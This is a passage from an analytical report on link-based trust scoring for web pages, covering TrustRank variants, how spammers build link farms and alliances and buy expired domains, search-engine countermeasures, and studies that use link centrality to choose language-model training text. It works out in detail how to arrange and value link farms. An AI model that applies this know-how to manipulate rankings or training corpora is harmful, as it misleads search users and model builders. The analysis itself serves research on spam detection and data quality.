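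Topical TrustRank calculates trust scores separately for each topic and adds them without weighting by the number of seeds. The paper illustrates the difference with eight web pages and two topics, one with a single seed and the other with two. Ordinary TrustRank gives 0.060 to a page one link away from the single seed, but 0.085 to a page two links away from the other topic's seeds. When the two topics count equally, the nearer page scores 0.173 and the farther one 0.152.

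Wu and colleagues tested this on about 350,000 Swiss sites. A search engine company had labelled 3,589 of them as spam. The seeds were 20,005 sites from a web directory, covering 20 topics. As in the AltaVista experiment, they divided the sites into 20 buckets, then counted the labelled spam sites in the top ten buckets.

| Method | Spam sites in the top ten buckets |
|---|---|
| PageRank | 90 |
| TrustRank | 58 |
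| TrustRank with seeds split at random (average of ten trials) | 55 |
| Topical TrustRank | 42 |
| Topical TrustRank with all improvements | 33 |

The random splits scored from 46 to 74, all worse than the split by topic, so the improvement doesn't come just from dividing up the seeds. The last row combines 326 narrower topics with extra weight for seeds and topics with high PageRank, and drops the half of each topic's seeds with the lowest trust scores. This filtering makes sense because 95 of the labelled spam sites were among the directory's seeds.

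Treating topics equally lowers spam in large communities but raises it in small ones, where a spammer now needs to trick fewer sites to gain the same trust. Using more seeds doesn't guarantee good coverage. In another test, on 65 million pages from 2001, Wu and colleagues used about 194,000 seed pages and still failed to reach roughly 80% of the graph.

### Combining trust and distrust

Since trust and distrust scores are wrong in different ways, researchers also tried using both. In *Propagation of Trust and Distrust*, Guha, Kumar and colleagues had studied this for people who rate one another. People can state their distrust explicitly in such ratings, but web links have no way to express it, so a search engine has to infer it from a list of known spam.

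A simple combination subtracts one score from the other. In the worked graph, with A as the trusted seed and S as the known spam page, the results after B's link are:

| Page | Trust | Distrust | Difference (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.309 | 0.178 | 0.131 |
| C | 0.187 | 0.152 | 0.036 |
| B | 0.131 | 0.134 | −0.003 |
| Each farm page | 0.057 | 0.070 | −0.013 |
| S | 0.201 | 0.327 | −0.126 |

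Now all three honest pages rank above the farm, which neither score does alone. But B scores only slightly higher than the farm pages, and its score is still negative, so a search engine that removed every page with a negative score would remove B too.

In *Spam Detection by Extending and Propagating Trust and AntiTrust Scores*, Abou-Assaleh and Das used a graph of British hosts with 674 domains that people had labelled as spam and 3,100 good ones, including university, government and health service sites. Before calculating the scores, they enlarged the spam set with every host that linked to a spam domain, and the good set with every host that a good domain linked to. This gives the calculation far more starting points, but it also means that one careless link can get a host labelled as good or spam. In the worked graph, B would enter both sets, since A links to it and it links to S.

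Another weakness of subtraction is that the two calculations run separately, so S passes trust to its farm pages even after an inspector has marked it as spam. In *Propagating Both Trust and Distrust with Target Differentiation for Combating Web Spam*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2011) give every page a trust score and a distrust score, and let the scores affect each other during the calculation. A page with high distrust receives less trust from the pages that link to it, and a page with high trust receives less distrust. They report that this method outperformed other typical anti-spam algorithms by several criteria.

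The worked graph shows why it could matter whether a penalty is applied during or after the calculation. Suppose distrust halves the trust that S and the farm pages receive through every link, and the honest pages get no penalty. B's link then brings S only 0.028, and the farm returns about 18% of the trust that S holds instead of 72%. S's trust score falls from 0.201 to 0.034. Halving the score after the calculation would leave it at 0.10. The penalty has a much larger effect during the calculation because it applies each time trust goes around the farm.

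### Endorsement and truth

None of these algorithms checks the statements on a page. PageRank counts links as endorsements, TrustRank counts links that can be traced back to chosen sites, and the later methods adjust for links that seem to come from spammers. In the AltaVista experiment, a site was "bad" if it tried to deceive search engines, so a honey pot with an accurate copy of a manual would count as bad. The good sites included 13 that had no real content and served as targets for banner advertisements.

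People also link to pages they disagree with. A fact-checker who links to a false story to refute it passes trust to that story, just as a scholar does by citing a reliable source. Pages that make a false claim will also collect links from respected sites if many of the writers there believe it. This fits the results of Google's Knowledge-Based Trust paper, in which popular gossip sites had high PageRank but below-average accuracy.

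A corpus builder could choose seeds for their accuracy, using fact-checks or expert ratings. Trust scores would then measure accuracy only to the extent that accurate sites tend to link to other accurate sites. This assumption is stronger than approximate isolation, because a careful editor can easily recognise a page of casino advertisements but may miss a wrong figure in a well-presented report. The link-based predictions in CrediBench give the stronger assumption some support.

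## How web spammers beat link-based trust, and how search engines replied

Links from trusted sites are hard to get, so spammers first made their own. They built link farms, which are groups of pages made to raise the link score of a target page. When search engines began to discount link farms, spammers tried to get links from real sites, and later to get the sites themselves.

### The best shape for a link farm

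The farm in the worked graph had three pages, but real farms could have thousands, often generated by machine. *Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) worked out which arrangement of links gives the target the highest PageRank. In the best arrangement, each farm page links only to the target, the target links only back to the farm, and every link from outside leads to the target, because any other link wastes some of the score.

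Suppose a farm has k pages arranged like this. T is the target's score, λ is the score that reaches it through links from outside, α is again the chance that the surfer follows a link, and N is the number of pages on the web. The target divides its score among the farm pages, so each of them has a score of

αT/k + (1 − α)/N

All k pages pass their scores to the target, which also has its outside links and its own restart score:

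T = αλ + α × [αT + k(1 − α)/N] + (1 − α)/N

T appears on both sides. Collecting the two terms gives

T = [αλ + (1 − α)(αk + 1)/N] / (1 − α²)

The part in square brackets is the score the target would have if it linked to nothing. Linking back to the farm multiplies that score by 1/(1 − α²), which is about 3.6 when α is 0.85, the same factor as in the worked graph. This is because 72% of the target's score comes back on each round trip through the farm, and 1 + 0.72 + 0.72² + … is about 3.6. With 1,000 farm pages and no outside links, linking back raises the target's score from 128/N to 460/N, while an average page scores about 1/N.

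The same formula shows how much a real link is worth to a spammer. Outside links that bring in a score of λ help the target as much as λN/(1 − α) extra farm pages would. If a spammer gets one of the 30 links on a page with a PageRank of 3,000/N, λ is 100/N, which is worth 667 farm pages. Farm pages cost money for domains and hosting, so a spammer could pay quite a lot for a good link and still spend less than the equivalent farm pages would cost.

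### Alliances between farms

Two spammers can gain by joining their farms. These are the target scores for farms of 1,000 and 2,000 pages, in multiples of 1/N:

| Arrangement | Smaller farm's target | Larger farm's target |
|---|---|---|
| Separate farms | 460 | 919 |
| Every farm page links to both targets | 690 | 690 |
| The targets link only to each other | 1,242 | 1,310 |

Sharing the farm pages averages the two targets' scores, so the owner of the larger farm loses. Both owners gain in the last arrangement, although the total score of all 3,002 pages is the same in every row. A lone target must link back to its farm pages to recover any of the score it passes on, and those pages end up with more than half of the total. Allied targets can pass their scores to each other instead, which leaves the farm pages with the minimum score.

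In larger alliances, a big farm can gain or lose depending on how the targets link to each other. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina consider ten farms ranging from 1,000 to 10,000 pages. By their formulas, linking every target to every other raises the score of the smallest farm's target from 460 to 4,152 and that of the largest farm's from 4,595 to 5,200. If the targets form a ring, each linking only to the next, the score of the largest farm's target falls to 4,322. Its owner would do better to leave, or to charge the others for staying. A new farm is usually welcome only if it is about as large as the average member.

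### Detecting farms

The best arrangement is also conspicuous. Machine-made farms often contain thousands of pages with exactly the same number of links, far more such pages than the usual spread of link counts would produce. An alliance also has an unusually high ratio of its targets' total PageRank to the score they receive from other pages. For the two allied targets above, the ratio is 2,552 to 383, or 6.7, close to the theoretical limit of 1/(1 − α). But a circle of bloggers who often cite one another can also have a high ratio.

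Spam mass estimates how much of a page's PageRank comes from spam. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report that about 95% of the 25,000 sites it identified in AltaVista's index were targets of very large farms. These sites made up less than one in 1,000 of those in the index, so the method may have missed many smaller farms.

Other detectors looked for dense linking. Ghiam and Nemaney Pour (2012), in *A Survey on Web Spam Detection Methods*, describe one called Parental Penalty. It flagged any page that exchanged links with at least three others, then any page that linked to at least three flagged pages. The method was precise but missed duplicate pages. A later version compared whole domains and caught more spam, but with a greater risk of flagging honest sites.

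Spammers could avoid all of these methods by making their farms less regular, though they would lose a little PageRank. They could also stop using farms. *Link Spam Alliances Paper Shows Old School Techniques*, a post on the trade blog Search Engine Roundtable, objected that good link spammers no longer linked their pages to each other and just got links from as many pages as possible. The blogger hadn't yet read the whole paper, but the remark fits how many farm pages it takes to match an outside link.

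### Getting links from real sites

The easiest real links to get were those that spammers could add themselves. Farooq lists blog comments, wikis, message boards and web directories that let visitors submit sites. Some spammers hid links from moderators by attaching them to a transparent image one pixel wide. Others repeatedly visited a site while giving their own address as the page they had come from. If the site published its visitor logs, the logs then contained a link to the spammer's site.

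Honey pots, which are useful pages with hidden links to spam, take more work but attract voluntary links from other people. Spammers also exchanged or bought links. Campaigners used links too, and by 2006 they had got so many sites to link to George W. Bush's page with the words "miserable failure" that Google returned it for that search. They coordinated other page owners instead of building a link farm, and owned few of the linking pages themselves.

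In January 2005, Google, Yahoo and Microsoft's MSN responded to comment spam by announcing support for a link attribute called nofollow. A site's software can add it to a link to show that the site doesn't vouch for the linked page. In the worked graph, if B's software had added nofollow to the link in the spammer's comment and the search engine had dropped that link, S would have kept its trust score of zero.

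Blogs could automatically add nofollow to every link in their comments, but this removed credit from honest links as well as spam. Wikipedia has marked its external links with nofollow since 2007, so search engines that ignored such links could not use the ones its careful editors had chosen. In 2019 Google said it would treat the attribute as a hint, which allowed it to count some of these links again. Nofollow also depends on the linking site's cooperation, and a site that secretly sells links has no reason to mark them.

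Links from good sites to spam are a more serious problem for TrustRank than for PageRank, because TrustRank assumes that good pages rarely link to bad ones. Ghiam and Nemaney Pour cite research that found many spam pages with numerous links from good pages. The proposed fix, LVTrustRank, lowers a page's trust if it gains links quickly. If a page doubles its incoming links without losing any, the formula squares its trust score, so a score of 0.1 becomes 0.01. The method found a few more spam pages than TrustRank but missed those whose links seldom changed. It would presumably also penalise an honest site that suddenly became popular.

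Fercoq (2012), in *PageRank optimization applied to spam detection*, measured how well such methods separated spam from honest pages in a British dataset from 2007. His own method, MaxRank, lets the random surfer ignore some links. It penalizes the surfer for landing on known spam, rewards it for landing on a trusted page, and adds a small penalty for each link ignored. The algorithm looks for the policy with the lowest total penalty, net of rewards. Without the penalty for ignoring links, the surfer would only cut off the known spam, and the result would give no information about other pages.

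Fercoq set each method's threshold so that it caught 80% of the spam. The last column is calculated from the precision, the share of flagged pages that were spam.

| Method | Precision | Honest pages flagged for every 800 spam pages caught |
|---|---|---|
| MaxRank | 0.87 | 120 |
| TrustRank | 0.30 | 1,867 |
| Anti-TrustRank | 0.13 | 5,354 |

At this setting, TrustRank wrongly flagged more than two honest pages for each spam page it caught. The comparison is a little unfair to TrustRank, because Gyöngyi and colleagues designed it to keep spam out of the top results. MaxRank's result is impressive, but it comes from the method's inventor and a single dataset, and spammers hadn't had a chance to adapt to the method.

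### Penguin and the choice of penalty

Google's best-known reply to manufactured links was the Penguin update of April 2012. It lowered the rankings of sites that Google judged to have broken its rules, for example through link schemes or keyword stuffing. Google said the update noticeably affected about 3.1% of English-language queries. It didn't publish the classifier or its error rate, so outsiders can't compare it with the methods in Fercoq's test.

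Penalising sites for bad links makes buying links risky, but a site's owner can't control who links to it. A spammer could buy bad links to a competitor's site and hope that Google would penalise it. Anti-TrustRank has a similar flaw. In October 2012 Google gave site owners a tool to disavow links, which left victims to do some of the cleanup. Penguin ran only at intervals, so a site that had removed its bad links might wait more than a year to recover.

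In 2016 Google made Penguin part of its main ranking system and said it now discounted spam links instead of demoting the whole site. This removes most of the reason to point spam links at a competitor's site. It also makes buying links less risky, because a spammer who gets caught loses the price of the link but keeps the rest of the site's ranking. These conclusions depend on Google's own account. Independent figures on how much link spam fell after either version would be more useful than the share of queries affected.

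### Buying a reputation

A spammer can get many good links at once by buying an expired domain that already has them, since the sites that link to it may not remove their links for a long time. A link algorithm treats the site as the same one that earned the links. The buyer also inherits some of the old visitors. Farooq adds that some search engines favor older domains because spam sites rarely last long, so the buyer benefits from the domain's age too.

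In March 2024 Google announced policies against expired-domain abuse, mass-produced content and site reputation abuse, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. Site reputation abuse, which marketers call parasite SEO (search engine optimisation), means publishing pages on an established site to benefit from its ranking. Google's examples included payday loan reviews on an education site and casino rankings on a medical site. The owner stays in charge and most of the site stays accurate, so checking the owner or sampling articles might not reveal the problem.

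Google began enforcing its site reputation policy in May 2024, relying on human reviewers, and still hadn't added automatic enforcement later that year. At first, publishers could keep sponsored sections in the rankings if their own editors oversaw them. In November 2024 Google removed this exception where the purpose was to exploit the site's ranking. Moving the pages to another part of the same site didn't get around the policy either, and Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) warns that doing so might look like evasion and lead to broader action.

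The policy affected ordinary business as well as spam. Many news publishers earn money from sponsored sections, product reviews that pay a commission, and commercial partnerships. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*, reports that a demotion could remove any of these from search almost overnight. A critic quoted by Tech Policy Press describes a vicious cycle in which publishers lose revenue, replace staff with cheaper freelancers, and then can't use freelancers for new commercial sections without breaking the policy.

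eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments* records that the European Commission opened an inquiry on 13 November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, a law that restricts the largest online platforms. The Commission is examining whether Google treats publishers fairly and without discrimination. It said that Google's anti-spam policy appeared to affect "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites," according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025). A breach of the Act can bring a fine of up to 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

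Google replied that the inquiry risked "rewarding bad actors" and that many smaller creators supported the policy, Search Engine Land reported. A small site that reviews products has a real grievance if a newspaper outranks it with reviews written by an outside marketing firm. *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, also argues that the policy generally spared sponsored content that was clearly separate from a publication's own. The disagreement is partly about which partnerships are legitimate, and a link graph can't settle that because the links look the same either way.

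By May 2026 Google had offered changes, according to Reuters' *Google offers changes to spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026). On 30 August it stopped applying these penalties to searches made in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) says it may instead separate the affected section, which would over time rank independently from the rest of the site. The penalties still apply outside the area. Some publishers will also be able to take a dispute to mediation after asking Google to reconsider a penalty.

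Separation is in principle more precise than demotion, because it only takes away the help a page gets from its host, while a demotion can push the page below the rank it would earn by itself. PPC Land points out that the two might have much the same effect on a coupon page that ranked only because a newspaper hosted it. Google hasn't said how long separation takes. Since the same page can now get different treatment in Paris and New York, researchers could compare its two rankings to see how well separation works.

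The announcement didn't say that the inquiry had ended, and the Commission doesn't appear to have closed it since.

### Why links alone can't stop fake sites

Spammers can always find a way to attack a score that depends only on the pattern of links. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric reputation function resists Sybil attacks, except trivial ones such as a function that gives every page the same score. Traupman explains that a function is symmetric if relabelling the nodes doesn't change their reputations. Ordinary PageRank is symmetric because a page's score depends only on its place in the graph.

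The idea of the proof is to suppose that a spammer copies the whole web, with a fake page for every real one and the same links between them. The copy has the same link structure as the real web, so a symmetric function must give each fake page the same score as its original. The spammer then owns a page that ties with the highest-scoring page on the real web, without any links from real sites.

*Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* (2018) uses the same construction to prove a broader result. Any ranking that ignores which pages are trusted must give at least half of the total score to one of the two copies. That copy could be the spammer's, because nothing in the graph shows which came first. A ranking can therefore resist fake pages only if it starts from pages that the spammer can't acquire.

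A spammer with a link farm doesn't need to copy the entire web, which would be impossible. The theorem covers only information in the links. A search engine can also use a domain's age, duplicated text or visitors' behaviour to tell the copy from the original, although spammers can try to fake these too.

Scores that measure trust from a fixed viewpoint avoid the copying attack. If the random walk restarts only at a trusted page, it never reaches the copy, however large the copy is. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, credit Cheng and Friedman with showing that certain asymmetric functions are fully Sybil-proof. Another approach is maximum flow, which treats links as pipes of limited capacity and measures how much trust can flow from the viewpoint to a page. A thousand fake pages behind one link can't together receive more trust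 than that link carries. Traupman notes that maximum flow takes a lot of computation.

TrustRank is only partly resistant, because a link farm can still multiply any trust that reaches it. Farach-Colton and colleagues' definition of spam resistance allows for this. In their model, a spammer can create pages and change their links for free but has to pay for existing pages and can't buy trusted ones. A ranking is resistant if some set of prices for the existing pages prevents the spammer from gaining rank cheaply.

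The prices depend on where the trusted pages link. If a trusted page links to only a few others, each receives a lot of trust and is very profitable to take over, even if hardly any other pages link to it. The search engine has to make those pages expensive to take over, for example by assigning a person to watch them. The theorem guarantees only that suitable prices exist, so an expired domain with links from a university might still cost very little.

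Making a ranking harder to spam can also reduce its coverage and accuracy. A ranking that scores only trusted pages would be impossible to spam, but it would ignore nearly the whole web. Starting the walk from a single trusted page skews the ranking almost as much. With the usual settings, that page gets at least 15% of the total score, regardless of its importance. Nearby pages also score too high, and distant ones too low. Pages that the walk can't reach get no score, like the sites without incoming links in the AltaVista experiment.

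Farach-Colton and colleagues reduce the distortion by running the calculation separately from several trusted pages, giving each page the lowest of its scores, and rescaling the results. A page that scores highly only because it is close to one trusted page loses that advantage, since its scores from the others are lower. The number of trusted pages can grow very slowly with the size of the graph. With k of them, spam resistance falls by a factor of at most about 3k.

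These guarantees assume that a random walk spreads quickly to every part of the graph, but much of the real web is harder to reach. If one starting point had no path to an honest site, that site's lowest score would be zero, so a group of sites in a minority language could disappear from the ranking. Adding a starting point inside the group wouldn't help unless the other starting points could reach the group too.

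### Lessons from the search engines

Google's browser toolbar used to display a rough PageRank for any page, which gave buyers and sellers of links a common measure. Search Engine Roundtable's *Is Google Manually Nailing Site's PageRank* (2006) describes people selling PageRank on eBay and then finding their own scores had dropped. Others faked the displayed score by redirecting a page to a high-ranking page such as Google's home page. These reports come from forum posts, but they show how a public score can attract fraud even when the fraud doesn't change the ranking. Google withdrew the toolbar score in 2016. Hiding a score makes it harder to trade, but it also prevents honest site owners from checking it for mistakes.

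Spammers also tend to exploit reputations that other people have earned. They posted in comment boxes, registered lapsed domains and rented sections of newspapers. The original judgement of the site may have been correct in every case. A system that relies on reputation therefore needs to notice changes of control, since an annual review of trusted sites would miss a domain sold the week after the review. The evidence that spammers use these methods is fairly strong because it comes from independent surveys as well as Google's policies.

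Search engines no longer rely on links alone, and may never have. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina wrote in 2005 that engines usually combined several ranking algorithms, and Google has long said that it uses hundreds of signals. Spammers probably have to work harder to fake several kinds of evidence at once, unless one easy trick fakes them all. But to judge how much this helps, and how much weight links still have, outsiders must rely on statements from companies that keep their formulas secret.

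Google relies on human reviewers for site reputation abuse, which suggests that some judgements are hard to automate. A paid review and an independent one can have the same links and a similar style but differ in why the publisher hosts them. Human reviewers can ask for an explanation and correct a mistake on appeal, but they can examine only a small part of the web.

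## Link scores as a way to choose training text

Search engines developed link scores to rank results. Common Crawl uses one such score to decide which pages to fetch, so the score shapes most open language model corpora before their builders apply any filter. Four recent studies examined whether link scores identify useful training text, and their results seem at first to disagree.

### Harmonic centrality

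Since 2017 Common Crawl has relied on harmonic centrality, which measures how easily a reader could reach a site by following links from the rest of the web. For a site v, it is

H(v) = Σ 1 / d(u, v)

where the sum runs over every other site u, and d(u, v) is the smallest number of links that lead from u to v. A site that links directly to v adds 1, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site with no path to v adds nothing. PageRank gives more credit for links from important sites, but harmonic centrality treats all sites as equal, as Baack (2024) explains in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*.

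Common Crawl describes PageRank as open to manipulation by link farms and harmonic centrality as harder to game. Harmonic centrality isn't harder to game in very small graphs. In the worked graph, before B links to S, three farm pages give the spam target S a score of 3, while the best honest page scores 2. A farm matters much less on the real web. Suppose 50 million domains can each reach a famous site in three links. If that site links to a new domain, they can all reach the new domain in four links, which gives it 50/4 = 12.5 million points. A farm of 1,000 domains would add 1,000 points.

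The same arithmetic makes a single link from a famous site extremely valuable. PageRank divides a page's score among its links, whereas harmonic centrality gives every link full credit, even if the famous site links to thousands of others. Burns (2026), in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data for AI Ranking*, advises marketers along much the same lines, and they have already begun to track their harmonic centrality in the hope of appearing more often in training data.

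### How the score divides up the crawl

Common Crawl engineer Sebastian Nagel described the procedure in his reply to Thrush's *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project* (2022):

1. The crawler keeps a database of known addresses. Each host or domain can have only a limited number of them, and the limit depends on its harmonic centrality rank.
2. Each address gets a score, based partly on centrality. The score rises with every day since the last fetch and falls with every day since the crawler last saw a link to the page. Errors such as a missing page lower it too.
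3. The crawler drops addresses below a threshold. It then takes each site's highest-scoring addresses until it reaches a second limit.

The database held 25 billion addresses in August 2023, according to Baack, and a monthly crawl stopped at around 3 billion. About half of the addresses in each crawl had appeared in an earlier one, partly because the most central sites always score well. A corpus that keeps a copy from each snapshot, as FineWeb does, gives those sites more weight.

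Harmonic centrality therefore acts as a source weight that most developers never chose. In a Mozilla survey cited by Burns, 64% of 47 language models used some filtered version of Common Crawl. The highest-ranked domains include Facebook, Google, YouTube and Wikipedia, and nobody checked their accuracy when ranking them. A high rank doesn't guarantee a large share of the corpus. Facebook, for example, has long blocked the crawler.

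### Choosing popular sites

Li and colleagues tested PageRank as a filter while building DataComp-LM. They took each host's PageRank from Common Crawl's link data, divided their web text into five groups by that score, and trained a model on each group. The five models averaged 26.1, 27.3, 26.6, 26.3 and 27.1 on the benchmark tasks. A model trained on a random sample of all five groups averaged 27.8.

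The team treated a one-point difference as within the normal variation between runs in another experiment of the same size, so the order of the five groups means little. But all five scored below the random sample. Limiting a corpus to hosts of similar popularity may itself lower scores slightly, however popular those hosts are.

Links did worse when they guided the crawl itself. *Craw4LLM* (Yu, Liu and Xiong, 2025) simulated crawlers on a stored collection of 900 million English pages. Each crawler started from random seed pages and followed links until it had 20 million pages. One prioritized pages with the most incoming links, a rough stand-in for PageRank. Another chose pages at random, and a third prioritized pages with high DCLM quality scores. In some runs, the first two crawlers fetched twice as many pages, and the DCLM classifier kept the highest-scoring half.

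The team trained a model with 411 million parameters on each resulting selection. They compared these models with one trained on pages from the top tenth of the whole collection by DCLM score, which they treated as the best possible selection. Jeopardy is a set of trivia questions that the model answers in its own words.

| Crawl order | Pages fetched | Share of the best possible benchmark score | Correct on Jeopardy |
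|---|---|---|---|
| Most incoming links first | 20 million | 69.5% | 1.4% |
| Random | 20 million | 78.1% | 4.6% |
| Most incoming links first | 40 million | 83.3% | 5.6% |
| Random | 40 million | 87.7% | 6.5% |
| Highest quality score first | 20 million | 95.3% | 13.2% |

The simulation gave link-based selection an advantage, because the crawler knew how many links each page had in the whole collection. A real crawler knows only the links it has found so far. Even so, choosing popular pages produced a worse model than choosing at random. The gap shrank as the classifier did more of the choosing. When both crawlers fetched 80 million pages and the classifier kept a quarter of them, the Jeopardy scores were almost equal, at 9.6% and 9.7%. Yu and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per row, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

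### Mixing the centre and the edge

The one positive result comes from a method called WebGraphMix. Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, used betweenness centrality, which measures how often a host lies on the shortest route between two others:

B(v) = Σ σ(s, t | v) / σ(s, t)

The sum runs over all pairs of other hosts s and t. σ(s, t) is the number of shortest paths from s to t, and σ(s, t | v) is the number of those that pass through v. If two hosts are connected by four shortest paths and one goes through v, the pair adds 1/4 to the sum. A high score means a host connects parts of the web that would otherwise be far apart, whatever those parts contain. In the worked graph, B scores 0 before it links to the spam target and 8 afterwards, because every route from the other honest pages into the farm then goes through B.

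The team computed scores for 13.9 million hosts and gave each document the score of its host. They used eigenvector centrality in place of PageRank, a related score, because it takes less computation. They then trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from the most central hosts, the most peripheral hosts, or a mixture of the two. The table gives plain accuracy, so its figures aren't comparable with the DataComp-LM averages, which adjust for guessing.

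| Training text | Average of 23 tasks | Jeopardy | Wikidata facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 39.8 | 15.3 | 58.9 |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | 39.6 | 15.0 | 58.4 |
| Highest betweenness | 39.4 | 10.1 | 59.6 |
| Lowest betweenness | 40.0 | 14.5 | 59.5 |
| Half highest, half lowest betweenness | 41.4 | 13.0 | 60.2 |
| Highest DCLM quality score | 42.3 | 26.8 | 60.2 |
| Half and half, combined with quality score | 43.8 | 27.1 | 59.8 |

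These results agree with the earlier ones more than the headline figure of 41.4 suggests. Choosing only central hosts did slightly worse than random sampling under either measure, as it did in the PageRank test. The improvement came from mixing and didn't depend on betweenness. An equal mixture based on Katz centrality, which resembles PageRank but doesn't divide a host's score among its links, reached 40.8.

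It's harder to explain why mixing should help. Badoni and colleagues argue that central hosts teach widely applicable patterns, while peripheral hosts supply specialised knowledge. But a random sample also contains both kinds of host. The mixture differs mainly by leaving out hosts with middling scores, and their argument includes no reason why those hosts should be less useful. In the PageRank test, the middle group scored 26.6, exactly the average of the top and bottom groups' results.

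The gain may also be partly luck. The equal mixture was the best of ten versions that used links alone, and the team compared them on the same tasks used for the reported result. In smaller models with 412 million parameters, the same mixture scored 31.5, a point below random sampling. The team suggests that small models lack the capacity to benefit from the mixture's variety. That could be true, but one larger size isn't enough to establish a trend.

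The published formula for combining centrality with quality scores gives centrality almost no influence. It converts each host's betweenness s into exp(s − m), where m is the highest betweenness of any host. Facebook has the highest, at 0.198, and most hosts fall between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁵, so nearly every host ends up with the same value, 0.82. Multiplying or dividing by a near-constant hardly changes the order of the documents. All 18 combinations that the team tried at the larger size beat the quality filter alone, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. If the team applied the formula as published, the quality score almost entirely determined which documents were chosen, and these gains must have some other explanation.

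### Factual knowledge

The nearest measure of truthfulness in these studies is a group of tasks labelled "Science & Factual Knowledge". The equal mixture raised the group's average from 34.2 to 35.4. Most of that gain came from a set of logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, on which the score rose from 21.3 to 27.0. The benchmark includes these puzzles in the group although they test no facts. Without them, the group's average rises only from 36.8 to 37.1.

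Results varied by task. Accuracy rose by 1.3 points on Wikidata facts, where the model completes a factual statement, but fell by 2.3 points on Jeopardy. MMLU scores stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they provide almost no information about the model's knowledge at this size.

Favoring well-connected sites did lower Jeopardy scores in both studies. Training on the hosts with the highest betweenness lowered the score from 15.3 to 10.1, and using Katz centrality instead lowered it to 12.0. In Craw4LLM, following incoming links also lowered the Jeopardy score. Popular and well-connected sites hold a lot of social and commercial text, which may contain fewer of the facts needed to answer trivia questions. The effect is small compared with that of the quality classifier, which raised the score to 26.8 without link data.

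### Why centrality predicts quality poorly

Ostendorff trained no models but looked more closely at the relation between links and quality scores. Differences between hosts account for 43% to 62% of the variation in page scores, depending on the classifier, so a good host-level signal could be very useful. The paper simulated a crawler that could fetch only 10% of the available pages and had to choose which hosts to visit first. Ranking hosts by their actual share of good pages collected 4.0 to 8.0 times as many good pages as a random order. Ranking them by harmonic centrality collected only 0.7 to 1.8 times as many, depending on the classifier, and covered about half as many top-level domains (endings such as ".org" or ".uk").

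Language partly explains the weak relation between harmonic centrality and the DCLM score. Their correlation was −0.083 over all hosts, but +0.064 within English hosts and +0.017 within the rest. The overall correlation is negative because centrality varies with language and the DCLM classifier favours non-English hosts, so pooling the two groups mixes differences between languages with differences between hosts.

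Correcting for language has a small effect. The correlation with the FineWeb-Edu score rises from 0.122 over all hosts to 0.237 over English ones, which is still too weak to judge a host by. Language also can't explain the main Craw4LLM result, because every page in that simulation was in English.

Ostendorff suggests that something similar may have hidden a benefit in the PageRank test, since hosts with different top-level domains went into the same five groups. The paper's breakdown gives this idea only mixed support. The DCLM score's correlation with harmonic centrality was slightly positive among government and non-profit domains, but negative among academic (−0.098) and commercial (−0.028) ones. Dividing hosts by PageRank within each top-level domain and training models on the results would answer the question better than correlations can.

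Reading a few pages from each host worked much better than counting links. The quality of three sampled pages had a correlation of 0.53 with the quality of the other pages on the same host. A simulated crawler that sampled three pages from each host, then fetched more from the best hosts, collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as one that crawled every host to the same depth. Centrality barely helped in choosing which hosts to crawl further.

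Harmonic centrality probably also excludes more text from less central sites than the estimate of 58 million missed pages suggests. That estimate includes only pages with known addresses, and the first limit in Nagel's description keeps many of these sites' addresses out of the database. Such sites may not rise quickly, because host rankings change slowly. Rankings about 15 months apart still had correlations above 0.85.

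### Trusted seeds remain untested

All four studies judged links by benchmark scores or by classifiers that predict usefulness in training. None of the 23 tasks in the WebGraphMix experiments tests whether a model repeats misconceptions. A link score could predict quality scores poorly and still carry some information about reliability, as CrediBench's link-based predictions of expert ratings suggest, but these experiments would not have detected that information.

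They also tested only scores that start from the whole web. None started from sites that a person had checked for accuracy and passed trust outward, as TrustRank does. That approach is worth trying because Yu and colleagues found that pages with high quality scores tend to link to each other, and that a weaker relation remains between pages two links apart. If accuracy clusters in the same way, passing trust from checked sites could help identify accurate sites that nobody has rated. However, quality scores depend heavily on topic and style, which linked pages often share, so accuracy may cluster much less.

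A university group could run a direct test. Badoni and colleagues computed both centrality scores for the whole host graph in less than 9 hours of computation, by their own count, and each larger model took about 90 hours on four processors. A team could replace betweenness with trust scores from seeds checked for accuracy, keep the other steps, and add TruthfulQA and a test of planted facts. It would also need a second set of seeds matched for topic and style but chosen without regard to accuracy.

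Two later projects come close to filling the gap. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) passes trust between documents that a trained model looks up when it answers a question. Instead of web links, it uses connections made by a language classifier that judges how the documents' statements relate. The largest collection in the experiments had 1,037 documents, far fewer than a pretraining corpus.

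Common Crawl has begun to add human-reviewed seeds. Researchers in Qatar donated 30,000 domains from the Arabic-speaking world, each with a human judgement of its overall quality, according to Common Crawl's *How we filtered, geolocated and categorised a donation of Arabic seed domains*. The crawler explores outward from such seeds, which should bring in more text from regions it covers poorly. But the seeds only determine where the crawler starts, and overall quality is a broader judgement than accuracy. No published study appears to have trained a model on text weighted by trust from seeds checked for accuracy and then measured the model's truthfulness.

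## How trusted status can be bought, borrowed or imitated

An attacker can exploit source weights without changing the ratings, by getting hostile text into the corpus under the name of a highly weighted source or in a style that earns a high quality score. Web spammers often exploited other sites' reputations in this way, and researchers have since measured how well similar methods would work on training data. They mostly simulated the attacks, because a real one could harm anyone who used the data.

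### Buying a domain that a dataset already lists

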